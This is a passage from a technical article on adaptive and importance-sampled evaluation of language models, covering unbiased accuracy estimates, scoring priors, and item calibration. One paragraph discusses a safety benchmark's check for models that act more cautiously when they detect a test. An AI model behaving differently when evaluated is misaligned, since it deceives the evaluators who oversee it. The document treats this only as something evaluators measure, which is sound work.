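An item that the evaluator was unlikely to draw gets a large weight, because it stands in for many others that the draw missed. To find the average of the estimate over all possible draws, multiply each value by its probability:

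Σ q × y / (N·q) = (1/N) Σ y

The sampling probabilities cancel and leave the true accuracy. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

This estimate ignores whatever the evaluator can predict about the other questions. The augmented estimate starts from the predictions, written p, and uses the drawn item to correct them:

(1/N) Σ p + (y − p) / (N·q)

The first term is the average prediction over the whole bank. The second is the prediction error on the drawn item, weighted as before. Averaged over all possible draws, the whole expression is

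(1/N) Σ p + (1/N) Σ (y − p) = (1/N) Σ y

The predictions cancel too. The proof holds even if they are inaccurate, so they can come from an IRT model with bad parameters or from guesswork.

The proof requires every item to have a non-zero probability of selection, unless its prediction is exactly right. The evaluator must also fix p and q before seeing the drawn item's answer, although both can depend on all earlier answers. Each step of a longer test then gives an unbiased estimate, and the average of these estimates is also unbiased.

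Even when the evaluator's choice of questions drops out of the likelihood, the scoring prior and item parameters still affect the score. When the predictions are corrected, neither these nor the starting ability estimate biases the estimated accuracy. The starting estimate affects the first sampling probabilities, and the scoring prior and item parameters affect the predictions and later sampling probabilities, but all three can change only how widely the accuracy estimates scatter around the true accuracy.

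### Ten questions with bad predictions

For example, a question bank might contain five maths questions and five history questions. A language model would get three maths questions and one history question right, so its true accuracy is 40%. The evaluator believes the model has a 50% chance of getting each maths question right and a 90% chance for each history question. The average prediction is 70%, which is 30 points too high.

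History looks like a waste of time to this evaluator, who gives each maths question a 16% chance of selection and each history question a 4% chance. A single draw can turn out in four ways:

| Item drawn | Chance | Correction, in points | Augmented estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answered right | 48% | +31.25 | 101.25% |
| Maths, answered wrong | 32% | −31.25 | 38.75% |
| History, answered right | 4% | +25 | 95% |
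| History, answered wrong | 16% | −225 | −155% |

None of these estimates is useful on its own, and two are impossible accuracies because they fall outside 0% to 100%. But their average, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 40%. The evaluator shouldn't trim the impossible values to fit that range, because trimming before averaging would bring the bias back.

The correction works because the evaluator still sometimes draws history questions. If the evaluator drew only maths questions, each with a 20% chance, the same formula would give 95% after a right answer and 45% after a wrong one. Since the model answers 60% of maths questions correctly, these estimates would average 75%. The formula would correct the maths prediction from 50% to the true 60%, but leave the history prediction at 90% when the truth is 20%. Drawing more maths questions would make the evaluator more confident in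 the 75% without correcting the history prediction.

### The cost of small probabilities

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. In the example, the evaluator draws a history question only one time in five. Over ten draws, with repeats allowed, about 11% of tests contain no history questions, and their estimates average 76%. Other tests include several history questions that the model answered wrong, and their estimates are far too low.

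The next table shows how much the estimates scatter around 40% after 100 draws from a larger bank with the same mix of questions and answers.

| Sampling probabilities | Predictions | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 4.9 |
| Favouring maths | None | 5.3 |
| Equal | As in the example | 6.0 |
| Favouring maths | As in the example | 8.9 |

The first row is the plain average over random questions. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier, especially when the evaluator also avoids the questions where the predictions fail. These two mistakes tend to occur together because an evaluator who is wrongly confident about a question is less likely to ask it.

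A standard adaptive test violates the non-zero condition because, at each step, it selects the most informative question with probability 1 and every other question with probability 0. When q = 1, the correction in the augmented formula only replaces the prediction for the selected question with its actual answer. The result is p-IRT, which leaves the predictions for unasked questions uncorrected. Drawing at random from the five most informative questions, as Li and colleagues do, still gives every other question a probability of 0.

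A simple fix is to draw uniformly from the whole bank on a random one in ten steps, and from the top five on the rest. No question then has a weight above 10. But nearly every question outside the top five has a weight of about 10, so the estimate of accuracy needs roughly ten times as many questions as it would if every draw were uniform. Estimating ability and estimating accuracy call for different samples, because Fisher information favours a few questions whose difficulty is near the model's ability, while every question in the bank counts equally towards accuracy.

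### From image labels to language models

Importance sampling, which weights results by sampling probability, dates from the 1950s. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) draws on it to estimate a machine-learning model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, when each test example needs an expensive label from a human expert. A plain average over the examples on which the model is least certain overstates the loss, because those examples tend to be harder than usual.

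They correct for this with weights designed for sampling without repeats. If the evaluator will label M of N examples, the example drawn at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1)

When every remaining example has the same chance of being drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and all the weights are 1, so the estimate is the plain average. An example drawn with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half, as long as the labelled examples are a small fraction of the total. If the evaluator labels every example, the weights are again 1.

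The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the loss on each example. If a model gets six of ten answers wrong and the evaluator could draw only from those six, each with probability 1/6, a single draw would give the exact error rate, 1/(10 × 1/6) = 60%. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, called a surrogate. They also set a minimum probability for every example so that the weights stay bounded if the surrogate is badly wrong.

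On simpler image datasets, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on the harder CIFAR-100 about half. It did worse than random sampling in one experiment, where Kossen and colleagues first used an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose its test examples. The classifier had been trained on only 250 examples, and they suspect that its uncertainty estimates were poor. Using a different kind of model, a random forest, as the surrogate gave the best results in that experiment. The random forest was not much more accurate than the classifier, but it made different mistakes, so it helped to find the classifier's.

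*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same weights to language models. It notes that random sampling is already unbiased, so active sampling can improve on it only by reducing variance.

Two methods from 2026 use the augmented form. *CELEUS* (2026) adds up the answers observed so far, fills in the rest with a surrogate's predictions, and corrects the total with the weighted error on the newly drawn question. The evaluator draws questions without repeats and keeps every selection probability above a floor. In its experiments, this reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the methods it was compared against. The method reduces only the grading, because it chooses questions using the tested model's answers to the whole pool, so the model still has to answer every question. That suits a benchmark where human experts mark the answers.

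Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, aim to evaluate a model on fewer questions. They predict each answer from the records of earlier models and draw questions based on those predictions. Their theory shows that very small sampling probabilities slow the method down because they allow extreme corrections. In their experiments on synthetic data, drawing questions with equal probability sometimes beat the more elaborate rules. Both 2026 methods are designed mainly to produce confidence intervals that stay valid when the evaluator checks them after every answer.

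### What a correct response model saves

Defenders of p-IRT can reply that the correction discards information. If the response model is right, the evaluator doesn't need to keep checking questions whose answers the model already predicts well, and can use every question to measure ability.

The calculation below shows how much this helps for a large Rasch bank whose difficulties are normally distributed, with standard deviation 2, around the ability of the model under test. All the methods compared reach the same precision for full-benchmark accuracy, and the two corrected methods have correct predictions from the start.

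| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Plain average over random questions | 100 |
| Equal probabilities, corrected predictions | 61 |
| Best possible probabilities, corrected predictions | 55 |
| Adaptive test with p-IRT | 37 |

The adaptive test needs about a third fewer questions than the best corrected method. The table also helps explain why equal probabilities did so well for Hsu and Shekhar. Good predictions reduce the number of questions from 100 to 61, and the best choice of probabilities saves only six more.

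Any bias in p-IRT matters more as the test gets longer. If faulty parameters bias p-IRT by 1 point in this bank, its mean squared error stays below that of corrected predictions with equal probabilities up to about 600 questions. This limit drops to about 150 questions with a bias of 2 points and about 66 with a bias of 3 points.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* reports a case that favours p-IRT. It calibrated a benchmark of 519 questions on 287 runs of a company's data-analysis agent, and then tested 287 later runs of the same agent. The best adaptive test used a two-parameter model with several abilities.

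| Questions asked | Random questions, plain average | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Random sampling needed more than 300 questions to match the error of 1.03 percentage points that the best adaptive test reached with 200. The agent changed gradually, so its earlier runs helped predict which questions would be hard for it in later runs. Even so, the response model mattered, since the Rasch version had almost no advantage at 100 questions.

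A developer who reruns the same benchmark on successive versions of one system is therefore well placed to use p-IRT, and can occasionally check it against a full run. p-IRT is poorly suited to the first test of a model much stronger than its predecessors, because predictions from old parameters have been less accurate than a plain average in that case. An evaluator who can't tell which case applies can draw questions with equal probability and correct the predictions. In the Rasch bank, this takes 61 questions instead of 37 if the response model is right. If the predictions are as bad as those in the ten-question example, the standard deviation after 100 questions is 6.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the plain average, but the estimate is still unbiased.

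## How much the prior on ability moves the final score

Random sampling with known probabilities can correct an accuracy estimate for bad predictions. But most adaptive tests report an ability estimate, and a prior used in scoring affects that estimate however the evaluator chose the questions. The prior barely changes the score in a well-matched test of a few hundred questions. In a test of ten to thirty questions, it can move the score by several tenths of a unit, with the largest shifts for unusually strong or weak models.

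### The weight of the prior

Suppose the scoring prior is normal, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. After enough answers, the likelihood is also close to a normal curve. It peaks at the maximum likelihood estimate, written m here, and it is narrower the larger the total Fisher information I. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of the posterior is then

−(θ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) − I(θ − m)² / 2

The posterior peaks where the slope of this expression is zero:

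(θ − μ₀)/σ₀² + I(θ − m) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = w·μ₀ + (1 − w)·m, where w = (1/σ₀²) / (1/σ₀² + I)

The score is a weighted average of the prior mean and the ability estimated from the answers. The posterior is normal in this approximation, so its mode and mean are equal and the formula applies to both MAP and EAP. Each new answer increases the information I but doesn't change the prior precision 1/σ₀², so the prior's weight falls as the test goes on. A standard normal prior carries one unit of information, the same as four Rasch questions whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

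The table gives the weight of a standard normal prior in several tests, and the score of a model whose answers alone would put it at 2.

| Test | Information | Weight of the prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Rasch items, well matched | 2.5 | 29% | 1.43 |
| 30 Rasch items, well matched | 7.5 | 12% | 1.76 |
| Any items, stopping at a standard error of 0.3 | 11.1 | 8% | 1.83 |
| Any items, stopping at a standard error of 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 1.98 |
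| 30 Rasch items, all two units too easy | 3.1 | 24% | 1.52 |

The prior's weight in the final score falls quickly when items are more discriminating. Ten well-matched items with a = 2 provide 10 units of information, which reduces the prior's weight to 9%, compared with 29% for ten items with a = 1.

The prior moves a score by its weight multiplied by the gap between the prior mean and m, the ability estimate from the model's answers alone. Both the weight and the gap can be large for a new model that is stronger than its predecessors. Its ability is far from the centre of the scale, which widens the gap, and the bank may have few questions hard enough to measure it precisely, which increases the prior's weight.

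### A check against real models

Zheng and colleagues scored their medical test by EAP with a standard normal prior, and the prior moves the scores because the questions are too easy for the strongest models. For comparison, they simulated 100 tests per model with randomly chosen items, each as long as that model's adaptive test. On average, the random tests put ability 0.130 below the full-bank estimate, while the adaptive tests put it 0.033 below. The strongest models were underestimated most.

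The formula predicts roughly this. Most items in the bank have a difficulty close to 0 and a discrimination close to 1, so a model's accuracy on the full bank indicates how much information a random item gives about its ability. OpenAI's o1 answers 91% of the bank correctly. Its 73 random items provide about 6.3 units of information, which gives the prior a weight of 14% and should lower the score by about 0.3. The same calculation for all 38 models predicts an average shortfall of 0.14. The close match with 0.130 is partly luck, because the approximation somewhat overstates how much the prior lowers strong models' scores.

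The adaptive scores are harder to explain. With a standard error of 0.3, the prior should have lowered the eight strongest models' scores by 0.15 to 0.2, but all eight scored between 0.08 and 0.26 higher in the adaptive test than on the full bank. The same published table contains the unexplained identical rankings, so these scores are weak evidence that adaptive selection solves the problem.

The centre of the prior is also questionable. A standard normal prior describes the medical students used to calibrate the items, whose average ability is zero on this scale. The 38 language models differ from that group, averaging about 1.0 on the full bank with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

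### When the prior changes a ranking

If the prior has the same weight in every model's score, it moves the scores closer together without changing their order. Stopping every test at the same standard error makes the weights at least approximately equal. A fixed-length test does not, because the item bank measures some models more precisely than others.

Suppose one model has a maximum likelihood ability estimate of 2.0, based on 30 questions that were all two units too easy for it. Another has an estimate of 1.8, based on 30 well-matched questions. The prior has a weight of 24% for the first model and 12% for the second, so their final scores are 1.52 and 1.59. The model with the lower estimate scores higher only because the bank had better questions for it.

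Hofmann and colleagues use MAP in fixed-length tests on checkpoints ranging from nearly untrained to finished models. The prior pulls the estimates for early checkpoints up and those for late ones down, which flattens the training curve. This flattening is unlikely to explain why their adaptive curves were so smooth, because shrinking a whole curve by the same factor leaves its total variation unchanged, and their random tests with IRT scoring used the same estimator.

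### Comparing the four estimators

Maximum likelihood and Warm's method don't rely on a prior belief about the model's ability, but their scores scatter more. For a test of 30 Rasch items, all of difficulty 0, we can calculate the errors exactly by going through every possible number of right answers. In the next table, the average error is the estimator's bias, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and scatter. At ability 0, none of the four estimators is biased.

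| Estimator | Typical error at ability 0 | Average error at 2 | Typical error at 2 | Average error at 3 | Typical error at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.38 | Infinite in 2% of tests | – | Infinite in 23% of tests | – |
| Warm | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −0.07 | 0.75 |
| MAP, standard normal prior | 0.33 | −0.40 | 0.52 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| EAP, standard normal prior | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.49 | −0.87 | 0.91 |

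For a model of ability 2, the weighted-average formula predicted a score of 1.52, but the exact averages are 1.60 for MAP and 1.66 for EAP. The formula overstates the drop because these items become more informative as the estimate falls towards them.

At ability 2, EAP is badly biased but still has a smaller typical error than Warm's method, whose estimates are right on average but widely scattered. At ability 3, Warm's method has the smaller typical error. Warm's method is therefore the better choice at both abilities for an evaluator who wants scores that are right on average, but only at ability 3 for one who wants a single test to give a score close to the true ability.

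Research on human testing found the same trade-off. Bock and Mislevy's simulations stopped each adaptive test at a fixed posterior standard deviation. Over most of the ability range, EAP scores then rose linearly with true ability, with a slope equal to the test's reliability (1 − w in the formula above). Weiss and McBride (1984), in *Bias and Information of Bayesian Adaptive Testing*, simulated Owen's method with an ideal item bank, which had suitable questions at every level. The scores were unbiased only when the prior for each test-taker was accurate. With one prior for everybody and a fixed test length, the bias was severe. In simulated fixed and adaptive tests, Warm's estimator did better than maximum likelihood and MAP on several criteria over a wide range of ability.

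Li and colleagues chose EAP for the adaptive test because it stays stable with few answers and uses what is known about the spread of abilities. For the whole bank, they chose Warm's method to limit bias across models with abilities from about −3 to 3.

Switching the whole-bank estimates to EAP cut the HellaSwag error by 0.07, so the two sets of whole-bank estimates must differ by at least that much on average. The prior is very unlikely to be the cause. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, and the adaptive tests reached that with an average of 41 items, so with a bank of 5,600 items, a standard normal prior should have well under 1% of the weight. The difference may come from models with very high or very low ability, for which few items are informative, or from the software's numerical settings.

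### Very short safety tests

The prior deserves most attention in tests of about ten questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) calibrated eight benchmarks of harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness on up to 192 language models. It estimated ability, where higher means safer or more truthful, using MAP with a standard normal prior. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The paper presents this as a 97% to 99% reduction in questions.

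If every item had a discrimination of 1, the prior would supply 29% of a ten-item ability estimate. The real share is probably much lower, because the items vary about tenfold in discrimination and the test picks the most discriminating ones. A regression fitted to the calibration models then converts the ability estimate and the share of right answers into a predicted benchmark score, which is the final result. The regression can correct for the prior's average pull because it is fitted to those models' shrunken estimates and full scores. This works only for models like those in the calibration, and a model that does much worse than any of them would still look too close to average.

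The prior can also distort their check for changed behaviour. The check compares a new 40-item ability estimate with an older one for the same model, to catch a model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test. If the older estimate came from a full benchmark, the prior has more weight in the new one. An unsafe model at −2 that had not changed would score about −1.82 on 40 well-matched items with a discrimination of 1. This apparent improvement of 0.18 is not far below the shifts of 0.24 to 0.35 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured when models were cautious only on selected items. Scoring the older record on 40 items too, with the same prior, would remove most of the difference.

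### What a wrong starting estimate does

A wrong starting estimate wastes questions, but in many systems it has little influence. Li and colleagues' starting value of 0 determines only the first item. From the second item on, the test uses the EAP estimate, and the prior in that estimate slows a strong model's progress from easy questions to harder ones.

Take the Rasch test from the worked example, with a starting estimate of 0, the MAP estimator and items of every difficulty. A model that gets every question right moves up like this:

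| Right answers in a row | Estimate, prior standard deviation 1 | Estimate, prior standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 1.54 | – |
| 10 | 2.54 | – |

Three answers move the estimate almost as far with the wider prior as ten do with the standard normal prior. If the model's true ability is 3, its first ten questions under the standard normal prior give 1.39 units of information instead of the 2.5 that well-matched questions would give, a loss equivalent to about four questions. That is a tenth of a 45-question test, but a test that stopped at ten questions would lose almost half its information and report a score nearly half a unit too low. These figures fit van der Linden and Pashley's view that a bad start is serious only in very short tests.

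An evaluator can use a wide prior for the running estimate, so that the test reaches the right difficulty quickly, and any other prior for the final score, since the selection terms still cancel.

Early mistakes by the model harm the final score more than a badly chosen starting point does. A bad starting point leads to questions that are too easy or too hard, and the answers provide little information about ability. But a strong model's slip on an easy question is misleading evidence that stays in the likelihood for the rest of the test. In simulations by Rulison and Loken (2009), reported in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, able students who made early mistakes could end up with scores well below their ability even after 45 questions, while weak students who began with lucky guesses gained much less. A less informative prior reduced the damage when combined with a response model that allows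 even the ablest test-taker an occasional slip. For a language model, such a slip might be a correct answer in a format that the marking program could not read.

### The case for shrinking scores

Defenders of the prior accept that it biases individual scores but argue that it makes them more accurate on average. If the models' abilities follow the prior distribution, the average squared error under the normal approximation is 1/I for maximum likelihood and 1/(I + 1/σ₀²) for the posterior mean. With 30 well-matched Rasch items and a standard normal prior, the posterior mean's average squared error is 12% lower. The gain is largest in short tests.

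In *SKILLEVAL*, for example, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each language model a separate ability for each of 100 skills, such as solving quadratic equations or keeping to a word limit. They fitted the prior to 3,048 earlier models. It includes the correlations between skills, so an answer about one skill also changes the estimates for related ones. Estimation starts from the average profile of those models. They then tested 200 further models from the same collection and measured, in percentage points, how far the predicted scores on five benchmarks were from the observed ones.

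| Answers | Prior, adaptive questions | Prior, random questions | Share of random questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Giving every model the same average profile, without asking it any questions, was more accurate than counting right answers on up to 100 questions. That is a strong result for the prior, but the comparison puts counting at a disadvantage. The 100 questions are spread over five benchmarks of very different sizes. Only about five come from the smallest, an instruction-following test called IFEval, and five questions are too few to estimate a model's share of right answers accurately.

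The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the first two methods use both a prior and a response model, while the third uses neither. Arda and colleagues did compare estimates with and without the prior, using the same response model, and the predicted chances of a right answer differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average. But the 20 models in this comparison had each answered all 7,618 available questions, and after that many answers any reasonable prior should have little effect. The comparison doesn't show how large the difference would be after 20 or 100 answers. An estimate without a prior would hardly be possible then, since many of the 100 skills would have no answers.

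The prior probably also matters more for the skill profile than for the benchmark scores. After 100 adaptive answers, predicted benchmark scores were within 1.1 points of the accuracy calculated from all the answers. Estimates of individual skills had an average correlation of only 0.53 with estimates that used all the answers and no prior. An apparent weakness in one skill after a short test may therefore mostly reflect what earlier models were like.

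### A verdict on one model

An average over many models is little comfort to someone deciding about a single one. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean has a smaller expected squared error than maximum likelihood only if the model's ability lies within

√(2 + 1/I)

of the prior mean. For 30 well-matched Rasch items, this distance is 1.46. The prior helps about 86% of a normal population and makes the estimate worse for the top 7% and the bottom 7%. (When the questions are badly matched, the approximation breaks down and the limit lies further out. In the exact calculation above, EAP still had a smaller typical error than Warm's method at ability 2.)

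The prior makes models in the top and bottom 7% look closer to average than they are. Developers hope their next model will be in the top 7%, where the prior would understate a dangerous capability. Evaluators most need a reliable result in the bottom 7% of a safety benchmark, where the prior would overstate a model's safety.

A Bayesian can justify pulling a very high score on a short test towards the average, because many models with such scores were lucky. This correction is right if the model is a typical draw from the population behind the prior. A new flagship model isn't, since its developer has spent more on it so that it will beat earlier models. The choice of prior therefore depends on which population the model belongs to, and the answers in a short test can't settle that. Some evaluators would choose the prior using information from outside the test, such as the model's family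 or size.

The arithmetic implies that EAP scoring suits a leaderboard of many similar models, but a decision about one exceptional model should not rest on a score if the conclusion depends on the prior.

### Rescoring the same answers

An evaluator can check whether a conclusion depends on the prior by rescoring the same answers under different priors. This is valid even though the original prior helped choose the questions, because the selection terms cancel under any scoring prior.

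Suppose a developer has agreed to extra safeguards for any model with an ability above 2, and the maximum likelihood estimate for a new model is 2.2.

| Scoring prior | Score after 30 well-matched Rasch items | Score at a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.12 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.94 | 2.18 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
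| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| None (maximum likelihood) | 2.20 | 2.20 |

After 30 items, whether the safeguards apply depends on the prior. At a standard error of 0.1, which requires at least 400 Rasch items, all five scores are above the threshold. The evaluator should include at least one prior centred where strong recent models score and one wide enough to have little influence. The evaluator should also publish the answers and item parameters so that others can try their own priors.

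If the verdict changes with the prior, asking more questions usually settles the verdict, provided that the questions match the model's ability. When the bank has nothing hard enough, adding easier questions helps only slowly. Another 30 questions that are two units too easy reduce the weight of a standard normal prior only from 24% to 14%, so the evaluator would do better to write harder ones.

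## When outside information about the model chooses the questions

Before a test begins, an evaluator usually knows who developed the model, how large it is, how its previous checkpoint scored and what results the developer has published. Using this information only to choose the questions does little harm to the score. The effect is larger if the evaluator also uses it to set the scoring prior, because two models can then get different scores for identical answers. Choosing questions this way can also distort the item parameters if the evaluator later uses the answers to recalibrate the bank.

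### Internal and external selection

Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, call selection internal when it depends on answers given in the test. They call it external when it depends on information collected separately, such as a student's level of education. Write g for the set of questions that a test-taker gets and u for the test-taker's answers. Internal selection satisfies

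Pr(g | θ, u) = Pr(g | u)

Among test-takers with the same recorded answers, the able and the less able are equally likely to get the hard questions. The proof that the selection terms cancel relies on this condition. External selection satisfies a different one:

Pr(g | θ, u) = Pr(g | θ)

Test-takers who get the hard questions are no more likely to answer any particular question correctly than others of the same ability. They do tend to be more able than others who gave the same answers, because the evaluator expected more of them based on information that isn't in the answers.

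### Using the information only to choose questions

An evaluator might start a model on hard questions because it comes from a strong family, choose later questions adaptively, and score the answers with known item parameters. The evaluator chooses each question using only this outside information and the recorded answers, not the model's true ability, so the selection terms still cancel and the maximum likelihood estimate needs no correction.

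A Bayesian score that uses the same prior π(θ) for every model leaves out the outside information z, which is evidence about ability. A posterior that used everything the evaluator knows would be proportional to π(θ | z)·A(θ), where π(θ | z) is the prior for models with background z and A(θ) is the likelihood of the answers.

The loss is usually small. Suppose there are two equally large families of models, with average abilities of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The combined group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. If the evaluator scores every model using a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation, the prior gets just under 10% of the weight in each estimate after a test with 7.5 units of Fisher information, the amount in 30 well-matched Rasch questions. The estimates are then 0.10 too low on average for the strong family and 0.10 too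 high for the weak one. These errors come from the common prior, and would be the same if the evaluator had chosen equally informative questions using only the models' earlier answers.

Glas (2006), in *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing*, reached a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis and simulation. He found that when the item parameters are known, using outside information about ability to select items does not grossly increase the bias in the ability estimates. He found the same for tests that let people change their answers, where later questions may depend on an answer that is no longer in the record. An evaluator creates this situation with a language model by rerunning a failed task and keeping only the new result.

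The benefit of a better start is also small. Van der Linden (1999) showed how to use a person's background data to start an adaptive test with a question closer to their ability. *Influence of Intersectional Routing Modules between Dimensions on Measurement Precision* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that similarly choose a whole opening block of questions, using scores predicted from background data and related abilities. But in the earlier example of a model with ability 3, even a perfect initial guess would save at most the equivalent of about four questions compared with starting at 0.

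An evaluator's hunch about the model also counts as outside information. But if the evaluator formed it by trying the model on some of the bank's questions, the model's answers to those questions belong in the record.

### Information about particular questions

Outside information can safely be used to choose questions only if it concerns the model's general ability. Using information about how the model will answer a particular question violates the condition for external selection, and the score can then be badly wrong even if the item parameters are perfect.

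Suppose an evaluator tests a new checkpoint on questions that the previous checkpoint got wrong. Both checkpoints have ability 0 and all the questions have difficulty 0. The new checkpoint repeats the previous checkpoint's answer half the time and answers afresh the other half. It gets 25% of these questions right, so its maximum likelihood ability estimate tends towards −1.10 instead of 0. More questions of the same kind would not reduce the error. The evaluator could safely have used the previous checkpoint's overall score to set the starting difficulty.

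The same problem arises when an evaluator picks the questions on which a model is least confident, since the model probably gets more of them wrong than its ability predicts. An evaluator who wants to estimate accuracy on the full benchmark can solve this by sampling questions at random with known probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* does this, using a second language model to guide the choice of questions. The second model can be smaller than the one under test, and it learns the task from examples in its prompt instead of from further training. It doesn't need updating during the test, and the choices can be good even without predictions from the model under test.

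Few studies of language models seem to use a model's family or size to decide where a test starts. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, which reviews 119 papers, lists three kinds of information that methods use besides the test answers: features of the questions, earlier models' answers, and easily obtained signals from the model under test. It has no category for family or size, though individual papers may use them. Some of the methods it describes give every model a small common set of questions, find the earlier models that answered most similarly, and use those models to choose the remaining questions. This is internal selection, as long as the answers to the common set stay in the analysis.

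The closest common practice is to calibrate the items on models closely related to the one being tested, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* does with earlier runs of the same agent. This uses information about related models to set the item parameters rather than the starting ability estimate.

### Feeding the answers back into calibration

Answers from recent adaptive tests are a convenient source of data for updating the item parameters, but they can bias the calibration if the questions were chosen using outside information about the model.

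If the evaluator gives the family with average ability +1 only questions of difficulty +1, and the family with average ability −1 only questions of difficulty −1, each family gets half its questions right. A calibration that treats all the models as one population centred at 0 will then estimate every question's difficulty as 0. The next model of ability +1 to take the hard questions will also get half of them right, so it will receive an ability estimate of 0.

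Mislevy and Sheehan (1989), in *The Role of Collateral Information about Examinees in Item Parameter Estimation*, distinguish cases where background information about test-takers can make item parameters more precise from cases where the analyst must use it to get correct results. Jewsbury and colleagues conclude from their work that if information related to ability helped select the items, the calibration must account for it, usually by giving each group its own ability distribution. With internal selection, the answers already contain the information used to select the items, and adding groups makes the analysis wrong.

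Jewsbury and colleagues tested both analyses on both kinds of selection in a simulation with 60,000 test-takers, repeated 100 times. Everyone answered an opening block of 16 to 18 items and then an easy, medium or hard block. In the multistage test, the second block depended on answers to the opening block's multiple-choice items (internal selection). In the targeted test, it depended on outside information, which was used to divide the test-takers into three groups of 20,000 with average abilities of −1, 0 and +1. The researchers then estimated the item parameters twice, once treating all test-takers as one population and once grouping them by the difficulty of their second block. The single-population analysis suits the multistage test, and the grouped analysis suits the targeted test. The table shows the average error in each item parameter.

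| Item parameter | Multistage, one population | Multistage, grouped | Targeted, one population | Targeted, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, opening items | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination, easy items | 0.02 | 0.72 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination, medium items | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination, hard items | −0.01 | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty, opening items | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
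| Difficulty, easy items | 0.03 | −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty, medium items | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty, hard items | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

With the right analysis, no average error exceeds 0.05. Treating the three groups that take the targeted test as one population makes them look more alike than they are, so hard items appear too easy and easy items too hard. The same error is more severe in the two-family example, where the families had no questions in common from which to detect the difference between them.

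Grouping the multistage test causes larger errors in the opposite direction, because it uses the opening answers both as answers and to define the groups, which exaggerates the differences between groups. The resulting errors in discrimination would seriously affect an adaptive test. If the bank lists an item's discrimination as 1.7 when the true value is 1, the item appears to provide almost three times as much information as it does.

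A test that starts from a model's family and then adapts to its answers selects questions using both background information and earlier responses. PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, does this too, with education level, native-speaker status and familiarity with computers as the background information. Jewsbury and colleagues recommend that the calibration account for the background information and ignore the path that each person took through the adaptive part. For language models, this means grouping by family but not by which questions each model reached. Berger, Verschoor and colleagues studied similar mixed designs for calibrating school tests in *Efficiency of Targeted Multistage Calibration Designs Under Practical Constraints*.

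This advice is harder to follow with language models than with people. Each targeted group in the simulation had 20,000 members, but a family of language models might have a dozen, too few to estimate its ability distribution well. Jewsbury and colleagues add that external selection, unlike internal selection, requires enough items in common between the groups. An evaluator who plans to reuse the answers should therefore give every model the same block of questions as well as the ones chosen for it.

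The Rasch model can be fitted by conditional maximum likelihood, which needs no ability distribution. This method compares test-takers who got the same number of questions right on the same set, so their abilities drop out of the calculation. Eggen and Verhelst point out that it is valid whatever the distribution of ability, and according to Jewsbury and colleagues it works well for targeted tests without modification. Multistage tests need an adjustment for the routing.

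Outside information can also make calibration more precise even when the test design doesn't require it. Mislevy (1987), in *Exploiting auxiliary information about examinees in the estimation of item parameters*, estimated that in typical educational tests, facts such as age and courses taken added about as much information as two to six extra answers per student. That helps when each student answers only a few items, but it would hardly matter when calibrating with models that have each answered a thousand questions.

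Most published adaptive tests of language models avoid the problem because the models used to calibrate them answered every question. When updating the question bank, the simplest safeguard is to run the full benchmark on a few recent models.

### Identical answers and different scores

In *On the use of MCMC computerized adaptive testing with empirical prior information*, Matteucci and Veldkamp (2013) used background data about people both to start an adaptive test and to estimate ability. They report more accurate ability estimates on simulated and real data. An evaluator could do the same for language models by centring the scoring prior on the average ability of the model's family.

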